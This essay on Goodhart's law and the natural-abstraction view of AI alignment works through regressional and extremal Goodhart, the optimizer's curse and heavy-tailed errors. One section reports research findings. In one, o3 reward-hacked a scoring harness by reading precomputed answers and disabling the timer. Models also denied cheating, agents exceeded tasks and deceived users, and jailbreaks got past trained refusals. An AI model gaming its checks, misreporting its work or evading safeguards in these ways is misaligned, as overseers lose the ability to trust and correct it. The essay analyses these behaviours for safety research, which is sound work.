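A sceptical reader asked why it matters whether an AI uses human concepts if it always acts as well as one that does. Another participant answered that it matters when the AI acts unsupervised. While an overseer is present, the AI can predict what a real person will say. When it acts alone, there is no real response to predict, so it has to judge what a human would accept using some internal stand-in that agreed with the overseer during training. The sceptic thought that someone could always be present, and that the rest sounded like an ordinary failure to generalise, which better methods might fix. The reply was that the AI's predictions would stay accurate, so there would be no error to notice. It is also hard for experimenters to test how an AI behaves when they are absent.

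### Models that recognise the intent and do not follow it

Existing systems provide some evidence about the gap between the two premises. METR, a research organisation, evaluates AI systems on programming and research tasks. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests in which models got high scores by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the scorer's means of measuring the real running time.

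METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks it reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted, so it wasn't simply giving the answer that the question seemed to invite. Those other tasks may show a failure of the first premise, because o3 apparently misunderstood the user's intention. In the graphics case, o3 understood the intention but didn't act on it.

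Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR framed the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the stakes were somewhat contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed they were real. Hacking was also far from universal. An earlier version of o3 hacked in only 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could see the whole scoring function. Still, people paid to do METR's tasks had a similar incentive to cheat, and METR knows of only one who did so in a comparable way.

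METR's explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, including hacking. This is close to what the calculation about raters would predict. The obvious remedy is to penalise hacks that a second model finds, but that model's verdict is also a proxy, and METR warns that the penalties could teach models to hack in ways the second model misses.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later found that models asked about their attempts to cheat did not always admit to them, and called them wrong less than half the time. It concluded that asking a model is not a reliable way to detect cheating. These models may have had a different idea of what was allowed, or they may have had the right idea and not reported it. The same uncertainty applies in principle to o3's ten answers, although comments in its code openly described the shortcut,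 which gives those answers some independent support.

Concealment is another kind of evidence, since hiding something from a person usually requires some idea of what that person would object to. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for a 2026 risk report, lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. METR collected these cases because they were bad, so they show that agents sometimes do both, but not how often.

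*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post from February 2026, argues that models trained to refuse harmful requests have learned narrow proxies for the rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm. These proxies produce refusals on familiar requests and fail on unfamiliar ones. The post's evidence is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The rule is simple and appears throughout the training data, and developers reinforce it heavily and have strong commercial reasons to make it stick. If natural concepts came to control behaviour by default, this one should have. Yet people keep finding superficial changes of wording that get past it, even though the models can evidently tell that the requests are harmful.

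Several readers disagreed. One argued that a language model can play many characters and isn't a single agent, so a jailbreak often replaces the well-behaved assistant with another character and leaves the assistant's values intact. Jeremy Andreoletti replied that what matters is whether the system as a whole is safe. Alignment by default would have to make the good character both easy to create and dominant enough to stay in charge. He took jailbreaks to be strong evidence that the good character isn't dominant enough, but weak evidence that it is hard to create.

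The same reader also argued that many jailbreaks work by deceit. Someone invents circumstances in which helping would be right, and the assistant believes the story. Its moral judgement may be sound given what it has been told, and the trick could hardly work on a model without moral concepts. This is a good point about some jailbreaks, but others are strings of near-gibberish that don't persuade anyone. A model can also mislead itself. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after harmless training in mathematics or programming, models would reason their way past their own safeguards, for instance by assuming without evidence that a user meant well.

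Another reader thought that jailbreaks show that alignment is imperfect, not absent. That is probably the fairest summary of the evidence on current models, whose concept of harm clearly influences what they do most of the time. But if a concept guides behaviour only most of the time, what the AI pursues matches what people want only in typical cases, even if the concept itself is exactly right.

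Wentworth no longer looks mainly to training to close this gap. One approach he mentions is "retargeting the search": finding the part of an AI that searches for plans and aiming it directly at a concept the AI already has. Researchers would first have to locate the right concept. He warned in 2020 that they might not recognise human values inside a network, even if the embedding were simple, because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object to look for.

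## Regressional Goodhart: what a better concept removes and what uncertainty leaves

Suppose someone closes this gap, so that an AI has a concept of value close to the human one and chooses its actions by it. The proxy U is then the AI's judgment of how good a state is. Of the four mechanisms, the effect of this improvement is simplest for regressional Goodhart, because in the standard model its size depends only on how much noise separates the proxy from the target.

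### How the shortfall shrinks

In that model, U = V + X, and the error X is independent of the target. Let V follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let X be normal with an average of 0 and a variance of s. When both quantities are normal, the best guess of V from U is proportional to U, and the constant of proportionality is the covariance of U and V divided by the variance of U. The covariance is 1, because the error is independent of V and contributes nothing to it. The variance of U is 1 + s. So

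E[V | U = u] = u / (1 + s).

If s is 0.25, a state that scores 4 has an expected value of 3.2, which is 0.8 less than its score. The most likely combination of value and luck that adds up to 4 is also 3.2 of value and 0.8 of luck. A large amount of either is rare, but a large amount of luck is rarer because luck varies less here.

At a score of u, the shortfall is us/(1 + s). If a better concept reduces s from 0.25 to 0.01, the shortfall at a score of 4 falls from 0.8 to about 0.04. If the concept is exact and the AI knows which state it is choosing, s is zero and there is no shortfall. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable only for inexact metrics, and the hope behind natural abstractions is that the metric might be exact. Even an imperfect concept can help, because when s is small, halving it roughly halves the shortfall.

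### An exact concept and uncertain plans

Someone who knows exactly what she wants from a holiday can still book a bad hotel. Similarly, an AI with an exact concept of value still has to predict the results of its plans, and errors in prediction affect the proxy just as errors in the concept would. A natural abstraction could remove the part of s that comes from errors in the concept, but not the part that comes from errors in prediction.

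*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who takes such estimates at face value and picks the plan with the highest one should expect to be disappointed. Even if each estimate is right on average, the plan with the highest estimate will tend to be one whose error was favourable. Smith and Winkler define a plan's true value as what an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, while the actual estimate might come from a $50,000 study.

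Ben-Haim (2019) works through their examples in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If all the plans are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with a variance of 1, the winner, meaning the plan with the highest estimate, is overestimated on average by 0.85 with three plans, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The curse therefore grows more slowly as plans are added. His proof of the general result compares the winner with the plan that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that plan's estimate, and its true value is no higher than that plan's true value. The winner is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best plan, whose overestimate is zero on average.

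Errors that the plans share do less damage. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker then picks an overrated plan. If the errors are always the same, this happens 50% of the time and the curse disappears. An AI whose concept overrated every plan by the same amount would still rank the plans correctly.

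The curse is also weaker when some plans are clearly better than others. If three plans have true values of −1, 0 and 1, and the errors again have a variance of 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best plan 73% of the time. The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22, but *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced that figure to an error in the simulation.

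Their remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how good such plans usually are, and combines it with the estimate using Bayes' rule. In the normal model, this means dividing every estimate by 1 + s, which is the regression formula. The corrected estimates are right on average, even for the chosen plan, if the prior is right.

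But this doesn't recover the value of better plans that the decision-maker missed. Suppose the true values of ten plans have a variance of 1, and the errors in estimating them also have a variance of 1. The winner's raw estimate averages 2.18. The correction halves all ten estimates, which leaves their order unchanged, so the same plan wins. Its corrected estimate averages 1.09, which matches its average true value. The best of the ten plans is worth 1.54 on average, so the decision-maker still loses an average of 0.45.

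*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that the curse is that forecasts are overoptimistic, which doesn't mean the optimiser is making bad decisions. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between versions of a product after a randomised experiment, likewise separates the overestimate of the chosen version from the regret of not having chosen the best one. Someone who only wants to minimise regret can often use the raw estimates. Correcting the overestimate matters more when the decision-maker is comparing the winner with doing nothing, or considering whether to investigate further before acting.

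The correction can also change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. If one plan has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1, and another has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25, the corrected values are 1.5 and 1.6, so the second plan now ranks higher. An AI that made this correction would be wary of promising plans whose consequences it could hardly predict, which seems like a useful habit.

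The right prior is hard to find. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on large-scale online experiments at Meta, note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. A company that has run thousands of similar experiments can estimate a prior from past results. An AI considering a kind of plan that nobody has tried has much less evidence to base one on. Ben-Haim raises the same problem and suggests setting a minimum acceptable value, then choosing the plan that could tolerate the largest error in its estimate and still reach that minimum. This method needs a rough scale for the errors but no prior, and its goal is a good enough plan rather than the best one.

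None of this remaining loss comes from a difference in values. A person with the same information and goals would also miss better plans, and could do no better on average. The loss should fall as the AI gets better at prediction, which is one case where greater capability helps with Goodhart's law.

### When extreme errors are not rare enough

The distributions so far have all been normal. Extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare that a very high score almost always reflects some real value as well as some luck. Other distributions can behave very differently.

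In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how the expected target, E[V | U ≥ t], changes as the threshold t rises without limit. They prove one theorem for light-tailed errors and another for heavy-tailed errors. In both, they assume that the error is independent of the target and that the target has a finite mean.

The light-tailed theorem applies when extreme errors become rare faster than under any exponential distribution. Formally, for an error X, P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t rises. Normal errors satisfy this. If the target has no upper bound, its expected value then grows without limit as selection gets harder, however large the variance of the error, though it grows by less than the scores suggest.

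The heavy-tailed theorem covers *subexponential* errors. When two such errors have a huge sum, one of them is almost certainly huge by itself. The theorem also requires the target V to have a much lighter tail than the error X: for some p greater than 1, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) must go to zero as t grows. Nearly every extreme score then comes from an extreme error, so a high score carries almost no information about the target. The expected target falls back to E[V], its average before selection. The same division between light and heavy tails matters when training penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour.

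Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic Goodhart", but the outcome is only as bad as choosing at random. It can't be worse as long as the error is independent of the target, because a state with more real value is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as one with less.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look instead at the correlation between proxy and target among the top-scoring states. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation goes to zero, so that further selection is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that further selection is harmful. Suppose the target is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If the proxy's errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected target rises with selection and then levels off. If they follow a power law, the expected target rises,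 drops sharply, and then returns to its average without selection.

The drop occurs because power-law errors that exceed a higher level are expected to exceed it by more. A low-value state needs a larger error than a high-value state to pass the threshold, so when it does pass, it typically overshoots by more. Among the states that pass, those with the highest scores therefore tend to have slightly lower value.

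El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that a high overall correlation between proxy and target offers surprisingly little protection. Under their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14% of states but nothing more selective. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, by their approximate formula, a correlation of 0.99 stays useful down to about the top one in 50 billion. The heavy-tail rule is cautious. In one of their examples, the target also had a power-law tail, but a lighter one than the error's, and trouble began only at about one state in 4 million, whereas the rule's limit was one in 256. If the target has the heavier tail, the proxy works very well, because an extreme score then usually comes from an extreme target value.

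### Errors that depend on the target

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the strong assumption of independence and defines the cases mainly by what happens to the target. Goodhart's law is *benign* if the correlation among top-scoring states goes to zero but the expected target still rises to its maximum. It is *weak* if the expected target stays below some level short of the maximum, and *strong* if the expected target falls to its minimum. By these definitions the normal model is benign, and "catastrophic" Goodhart is usually only weak. Usage has not settled, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) still calls the law strong when the correlation becomes negative and selection lowers the expected target.

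If the target and the error are jointly normal and the target varies more than the error, the expected target still rises with the score when the two are dependent, but at a different rate. If the target has variance 1, the error has variance s, and their covariance is c, the expected target at a high score is about (1 + c)/(1 + s + 2c) times the score. When s is 0.25, this factor is 0.8 if they are independent, 0.73 if c is 0.2, and 0.94 if c is −0.2. If an AI tends to overrate good states, its choices will fall further short of their scores, and if it underrates them, the shortfall will be smaller. When c equals −s, the factor is exactly 1, as it is after the Bayesian correction.

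When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the target, a lighter tail can make selection more harmful, contrary to the usual advice. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the target is never negative and worse states tend to have larger errors. Selection then drives the expected target to zero, the worst possible value, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, moving to a lighter-tailed error distribution can reduce the expected target from about 0.01 to 0.001. With a lighter tail, only the very worst states can produce a large error, so a high score is stronger evidence that a state is bad. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that tail weight alone doesn't determine how selection affects the target.

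Making a concept more accurate for some states can lead an AI to choose worse ones. Suppose the target V is standard normal and the AI's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent of V, the expected value of V is a fifth of the score, so it grows without limit as the score rises. Now suppose the AI's concept becomes exact for states where V is above 1 or below −1, and stays as noisy as before for the rest. The expected value of V then approaches 1 as the score rises, because states with V above 1 hardly ever get the highest scores, which come almost entirely from states between −1 and 1 with large positive errors.

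### What a natural abstraction implies about the tail

The natural latent theorems limit only the average disagreement over ordinary states, not the size of the rare errors.

Suppose an AI's concept of value is exactly right except for one state in a million, which it overrates by 100. If the true value V is standard normal, the variance of this error is about 0.01 and the correlation between proxy and target is 0.995. The regression formula for normal errors would predict a shortfall of 1% at any score. If the AI picks at random among states that score at least 3, the expected value is about 3.3. But if it picks at random among states that score at least 6, which are about one in a million, the expected value is almost zero, because overrated states outnumber good ones in that group by roughly 1,000 to 1.

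These errors can't exceed 100, so they count as light-tailed, and the expected target eventually grows without limit. But it only starts to recover at thresholds near 100. The theorems describe what happens in the limit, and an AI may do all its selecting at much lower thresholds.

Testing the concept on ordinary states would rarely reveal such errors. A test on 10,000 random states would have a 99% chance of finding none. If the developers somehow knew how common the errors were, they could have the AI pick at random among states that score at least 4, about 97% of which would be good. But they can't work out that cutoff from the average error.

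Redundancy gives some reason to hope that errors will have light tails. If an AI can estimate a concept from many separate parts of a system, it can average the results, and averages of many small independent errors are close to normal. For example, each flip of a coin adds a little evidence about its bias. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every part at once, as when a thermometer with the wrong scale is used to take readings all over a room. Averages also approach a normal distribution much more slowly in the tails, where selection operates, than in the middle.

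There is a little evidence about the tails of existing proxies. Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. The scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal across 16,000 texts from a language model, but its results on random strings of text were ambiguous. Since sampling gives little information about rare cases, the researchers also ran a search for texts with very high scores, but it found only texts with modest scores. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but they warn that the errors are probably not independent of true quality and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

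Even an exact concept of the target would leave prediction errors, including rare but very large ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy and the target used the same formula for the user's satisfaction and the same figure for the user's original preference. They differed only in that the proxy underestimated how strongly exposure would change the user's tastes. In effect, the proxy had the right concept of satisfaction but a wrong model of the user. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the target, but the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this compelling evidence about real systems, but they suspect that heavy-tailed errors are common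 wherever an algorithm changes the environment it is trying to predict.

They also prove that selection can drive the expected target to minus infinity even when the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the target. In their construction, the error has a heavier tail for worse states, so the most extreme scores come increasingly from terrible ones. An AI's errors about value would have this pattern if the states it occasionally overrates by a huge amount were also among the worst. A small average error, even at every level of value, doesn't rule that out.

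## Extremal Goodhart: why agreement on ordinary cases does not carry over to selected ones

Extremal Goodhart gives a reason to expect the kind of rare but very large error that can ruin the choices of an AI that selects hard. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI's concept and the human target agree on almost all states as they ordinarily occur.
2. The AI could bring about some states on which they disagree.
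3. Some of those states score higher on the AI's concept than every state on which the two agree.
4. The AI chooses the state that scores highest.

It follows that the AI chooses a state from the disagreement set. If each concept simply sorts states into good and bad, the AI counts this state as good and people count it as bad. The first premise is only a concession to the optimist, because the conclusion follows from the other three however closely the concepts agree on ordinary states. A match on typical cases makes the first premise true but does not make the second false, which would require a match on all reachable states.

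### A correlation that fails at the edge

Garrabrant's mathematical example of extremal Goodhart involves a correlation and a limit on what is possible, but no mistaken concept. The proxy U and the target V are correlated, and each follows a standard normal distribution. He then discards every state outside the circle U² + V² = R². Someone draws n of the remaining states and keeps the one with the highest U. At first, increasing n tends to raise both U and V in the chosen state. But the highest U the circle allows is at the point where U = R and V = 0, so with enough draws the chosen state ends up close to that point.

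Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and R is 3, which discards about 3% of states. The best of 100 draws has an average score of about 2.1 and an average target value of about 1.4. The best of a million scores about 2.9, but its target value averages only about 0.5. The best of a billion scores almost 3 and has a target value of less than 0.1, hardly better than a state picked at random. Without the circle, the best of a billion would have a target value of nearly 5.

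In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Garrabrant find this variant especially frightening because weak selection may give no warning of it. In the example above, someone who had never taken more than the best of 100 would have seen only improvement.

Whether harder selection does harm depends on the shape of the limit. If U and V could each take any value between −3 and 3, the possible states would fill a square, the highest-scoring states would have an average target value of about 2.2, and harder selection would never do harm. Near the edge of the circle, however, a state can't have an extreme U without giving up V. A fixed budget creates the same tradeoff, since money spent on one goal can't be spent on another.

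Studying a related problem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled human value as a combination of many attributes and found conditions under which every proxy that omits even one attribute leads to catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) adds a condition under which some proxies that depend on every attribute are also catastrophic. So a developer who checked that an AI's concept of value included everything people care about would still have to worry about how the concept combined those things.

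### How quickly selection finds a rare disagreement

In the circle, the relationship between proxy and target weakens gradually. A concept could instead be exactly right almost everywhere and wrong on one small set of states. Suppose this disagreement set has a probability of 0.001 under the reference distribution, and the AI scores every state in it above every state outside it. The highest-scoring of n draws then comes from the disagreement set whenever any draw does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That probability is about 1% for 10 draws, 63% for 1,000, and 99.995% for 10,000. Yet anyone who checked the AI's verdicts on ordinary states would find 99.9% of them right.

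The danger becomes serious when the number of draws is around one divided by the probability of the disagreement set. A set with a probability of one in a billion would take about a billion draws to find, and no measured error in a natural latent could rule out such a set.

The winners can be close to ordinary behaviour by one common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a result that, when each winner is the best of n, the divergence between the distribution of winners and the original one is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For the best of 10,000, this is 8.2 nats, or about 12 bits. An AI could stay within 12 bits of its ordinary behaviour even if almost all the cases it chose were disagreements.

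*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) reports how the loss can grow with the number of draws, n. The winner outscores a fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1), but its true value can fall short of the best by an amount that grows roughly as √n times the root-mean-square error of the scores. If each disagreement overrates a state by 1, that error is about 0.03 in the example, and the product reaches 1 at 1,000 draws. At about the same number of draws, the winner becomes more likely than not to be a disagreement.

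Taking the best of n has one safeguard, because every state it returns came from the original distribution. If two concepts agreed with probability 1 on that distribution, no number of draws would turn up a disagreement. An AI that designs new states lacks this safeguard, because it might go straight to a state that nobody would draw in the lifetime of the universe.

These figures all depend on the third premise, that disagreements rank at the top. If the AI scored them no higher than other states on average, and with the same spread, the highest-scoring of 10,000 states would be a disagreement only 0.1% of the time. If the AI underrated them, it would hardly ever choose them, and people would only miss some good options.

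Disagreements are to be expected near the top, both because of the optimizer's curse and because high-scoring states tend to be unlike the ones on which the AI learned its concept. Gao and colleagues describe a simple case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model learns that length is good. Past some length this stops being true, but the training data has no answers that long, so the model keeps raising the score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) likewise assumes that outputs unlikely under the reference distribution are more open to this kind of exploitation. In experiments on models that control robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that overrated candidates got the top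 score more often as n grew.

Neither reason makes the third premise certain. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents the extremal argument with some sympathy but says its defenders need to explain much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

### When the AI's concept is not the human one

A natural abstraction might make disagreements less likely, but how much it helps depends on what causes them. In the simplest case, the AI's concept differs slightly from the human one. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that produces honest behaviour throughout training and testing but differs from honesty in some other cases. Natural abstractions would help most here, because an AI is less likely to end up with schmonesty if many different minds converge on honesty.

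Carlsmith thinks an AI with schmonesty might still be safe. He compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers are fairly good at the first task, although specially constructed images can fool them without fooling a person. The second task requires a much closer match to the human concept because it optimises for the concept directly. He thinks an honest person uses honesty more as a filter, rejecting dishonest options and then choosing among the rest on other grounds. An AI that used schmonesty this way would only have to classify its options correctly.

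This weakens the fourth premise, but choosing among plans that pass a filter can still favour the ones the filter wrongly let through. Suppose that one in a thousand of the plans that pass is dishonest, and that the dishonest plans earn the most money. An AI that picks the most profitable of 10,000 passing plans will almost certainly pick a dishonest one, even though it never tried to maximise schmonesty. Carlsmith counts this sort of problem, in which an AI finds a way around its constraints, among the biggest difficulties for the approach he favours. He adds that it would also arise for an AI whose constraints closely matched human ideals.

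### When the shared concept leaves something out

An AI could also share a natural concept with people exactly and still go wrong, because people care about something the concept leaves out. A participant in an AI safety mentoring programme made this argument in 2022. On Wentworth's account, a natural abstraction keeps the information about a thing that is relevant far away and drops the rest. For a diamond, what matters from across a room is that it is hard, shiny and dense. Those properties come from its crystal structure, in which each carbon atom bonds to four others, but another structure might also produce them.

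Suppose some developers want an AI to make diamonds. They train it in an environment that contains diamonds, find that it has formed the concept of a diamond, reward it for acquiring them, and confirm with interpretability tools that it now values them. The AI then looks for the material that takes the fewest resources to make and is still hard, shiny and dense enough, and fills the universe with fake diamonds. An AI that values happy people could do much worse if its concept of a person covers only how people look, talk and react. It might fill the universe with simple simulations that talk like happy people but experience nothing.

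Wentworth replied that inner structure can be relevant far away. His example was the typical DNA sequence of a common tree species. The sequence is hidden inside each tree, but trees far apart have nearly the same one because they inherited it from common ancestors. Even a lone strand of DNA would keep its sequence over time, and Wentworth counts time as a kind of distance too. People can also have a concept of something they haven't observed. Biologists knew that species had such sequences well before they could read one in full.

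The sequence is redundant in the sense used by the later theorems, because anyone could work it out from any one of the trees. This is a good answer to the claim that natural abstractions *can't* include inner structure, but it's less clear that it works when an AI makes new objects. Distant trees share the sequence only because trees copy it, and an AI that manufactures trees doesn't have to copy it.

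The AI might build an object with bark, leaves and roots but no DNA. In every tree it learned from, that form and DNA went together. One mind might classify trees by their form, another by their DNA, and a third might require both, and all three would have agreed about every tree so far. Under the natural latent theorems, these are the same concept, because each determines the others with probability 1. They differ only on objects like this one, which have probability 0 under the reference distribution. So Wentworth's reply gives a reason to think that the AI would *know* about the DNA, but it doesn't show that the AI would require it.

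Diamonds are a better example for Wentworth than trees. Physics connects a diamond's structure to its outward properties, and the same physics applies to anything an AI makes. A fake might have to match a real diamond's hardness, density and thermal conductivity, as well as what it leaves behind when it burns. The more of these properties the AI's concept includes, the harder it is for any material except diamond to qualify.

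Another reader of the 2022 argument thought there was nothing to fix. If something behaves exactly like a diamond in every external respect, the reader argued, it is a diamond for all practical purposes, even if its internal composition is different. Caring about an inner difference with no outward effects would mean accepting philosophical zombies, beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences.

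Even if that is right, it only covers perfect imitations. The simulations in the argument only have to match people in the respects that the AI's concept keeps, and a natural abstraction is supposed to contain much less information than the thing it summarises. A simulation could carry on an ordinary conversation and still differ from a person in many ways that an outside observer could detect. The AI's concept already matches the shared one in this case, so bringing them closer wouldn't help, and the missing property has to come from somewhere else.

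### When people have no settled answer

The human concept may not determine an answer for some new states. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who thinks that people's moral systems agree about everyday life because they all developed from the same everyday cases. Under nearly all of them, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But the systems diverge dramatically when people follow them to extremes. In Alexander's caricature, utilitarianism leads to a universe filled with rats on heroin, while religious morality leads to everyone singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones. The everyday cases can't settle which of these extensions is correct, or whether any of them is.

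A reader discussing Wentworth's differences with Yudkowsky compared people to a thermostat. A thermostat can be described as wanting its own sensor, the room or the whole world to be at the set temperature, and its ordinary behaviour fits all three descriptions. The reader thought that a superintelligent AI would face a similar choice in working out what people want, and that its intelligence wouldn't settle the choice, because choosing an interpretation isn't purely a question of fact.

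Such states have no human verdict for the AI to disagree with, so they aren't in the disagreement set, and nobody could say whether the two concepts matched on all reachable states. But the AI may still score some of these states without a verdict very highly and bring them about.

The AI cannot solve this problem simply by asking people what they think of each new state, because searching for states people would approve of is itself a strong form of selection. Demski and Garrabrant say in *Embedded Agency* that nobody could trust a person's judgment of proposals highly optimised to look good to that person. They suggest that the problem would therefore remain even if an AI's judgments about value perfectly reflected a human's.

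Later they say that no Goodhart problem would arise for a system that optimised what we want directly. The two claims are consistent only if what people want differs from what they would judge to be good when shown it. The target in Goodhart's law is what people want, so an AI with a perfect copy of human judgment would still be using a proxy. A natural abstraction would have to match what people are trying to judge, without their mistakes, and it is much harder to say what a match would mean there.

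### Whether an extreme case could still be a good one

Unfamiliar states aren't always bad. In the same discussion, one commenter predicted that an AI with an alien concept of "human" would replace people with something that satisfied its concept and used fewer resources. Another doubted that this would be so terrible, arguing that a computer emulation of someone's brain would be extremely different from a biological human but could still be human in the ways that matter. The second commenter suggested the same might be true of whatever most strongly triggered the AI's concept, a sort of "super-stimulus" of a human.

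This is more plausible for natural concepts than for arbitrary ones. When features go together because of how the world works, an AI that pushes hard on one may have to strengthen the others too. But it matters what the AI is maximising. An AI trying to make one being as human as possible has a reason to strengthen every feature in its concept of a human, whereas one trying to make as many humans as possible would look for things that only just qualify, since it could then use fewer resources on each. The hopeful view applies less to this second case, which includes the fake diamonds and the scenario that the commenter was answering.

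Carlsmith reports that image generators asked for the most cat-like image possible draw quite reasonable cats. He gives this little weight and leans towards a different test, searching for the image that a network is most confident is a cat. People don't necessarily know what tastes best to them either, so asking for a description may not reveal what would score highest on a concept under optimization.

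Carlsmith also has a more general worry that the extremal argument proves too much. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. If future minds lost just one part of it, such as boredom, they might spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience, and almost everything worthwhile would be gone. Carlsmith says extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this claim. If the correlation between two sets of values breaks down under extreme optimisation, the best state by one set's standards should be about as good as a random state by the other's.

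This argument isn't specific to AI and applies however small the difference between two sets of values, so it should apply to people as well. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians mainly want to prevent suffering. They often have similar backgrounds and ways of thinking, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the endless repetition that Yudkowsky finds worthless. Even reading a book or falling in love can slightly change a person's values, so someone who took the argument completely seriously would have to distrust their future self.

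Carlsmith (2024) says in *Value fragility and AI takeover* that he wouldn't be surprised if the futures other people would choose after reflection turned out to be "pretty great" by his own standards. He also describes values that aren't fragile in this way. Someone who only wants there to be at least one paperclip can be satisfied while leaving almost everything to others. An agent that cares even a little about other agents getting what they want may leave them well off if they don't want too much. And someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or rocks.

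Carlsmith accepts that fragility could be worse between people and AIs than between two people, because people are much more like one another. But two people from the same culture probably share their concepts about as closely as anyone could hope to share them with an AI, so comparing them indicates the most that natural abstractions could achieve. If a future optimised for one of them would be worthless to the other, then even a very good match wouldn't make it safe for an AI to maximise its concept of value. If the future would be good for both, an AI's concept could be slightly wrong and still be safe to maximise. Nobody knows which is true, because no person has ever been able to optimise the world that hard.

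Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the original examples, in which an AI gets everything right except for one missing value. In a recent comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that current technology isn't likely to come that close. He expects an AI to get some parts of human values roughly right in training, but he also expects the states that maximise those parts to be very different from what its developers hoped for.

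### When the effect would vanish

The extremal argument fails if any of its last three premises is false. The second is false if the AI can't reach any state where the concepts disagree, either because the concepts match on all reachable states or because the AI can't reach very many. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) addresses both possibilities. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people really want. It also proves that, under a mild condition, some proxy would improve on the present state of the world if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, however little of that information is available. The paper calls this second result "Goldilocks' Law".

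The first of these results is a serious problem for natural abstractions only if human values are very complicated. Natural abstractions are supposed to be short summaries, so they can't contain an astronomical amount of information. But a proxy can't contain more information about people's true preferences than those preferences contain themselves. If what people want has a fairly short exact description, a short concept could capture all of it, and the theorem's assumptions can't hold. The natural abstraction hypothesis, if it extended to values, would more or less imply that they aren't very complicated.

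The third premise is false if disagreements don't get the highest scores. One way to arrange this is to penalise unfamiliar states. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proposes a version of best-of-n that stays closer to the reference distribution, and its performance no longer deteriorates as n grows. However, the AI also passes over unfamiliar states that are good. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it is a serious drawback for an AI meant for inventing things.

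The fourth premise is false if the AI selects less hard. (Whether capable agents have to maximise is a separate dispute.) Demski and Garrabrant discuss *quantilization*, in which the AI starts with a distribution of options that people trust, keeps the top-scoring fraction f, and picks one at random. If the average error over the whole distribution is at most c, the AI will overestimate its choice by at most c/f on average, because in the worst case all of the error is in the fraction it kept.

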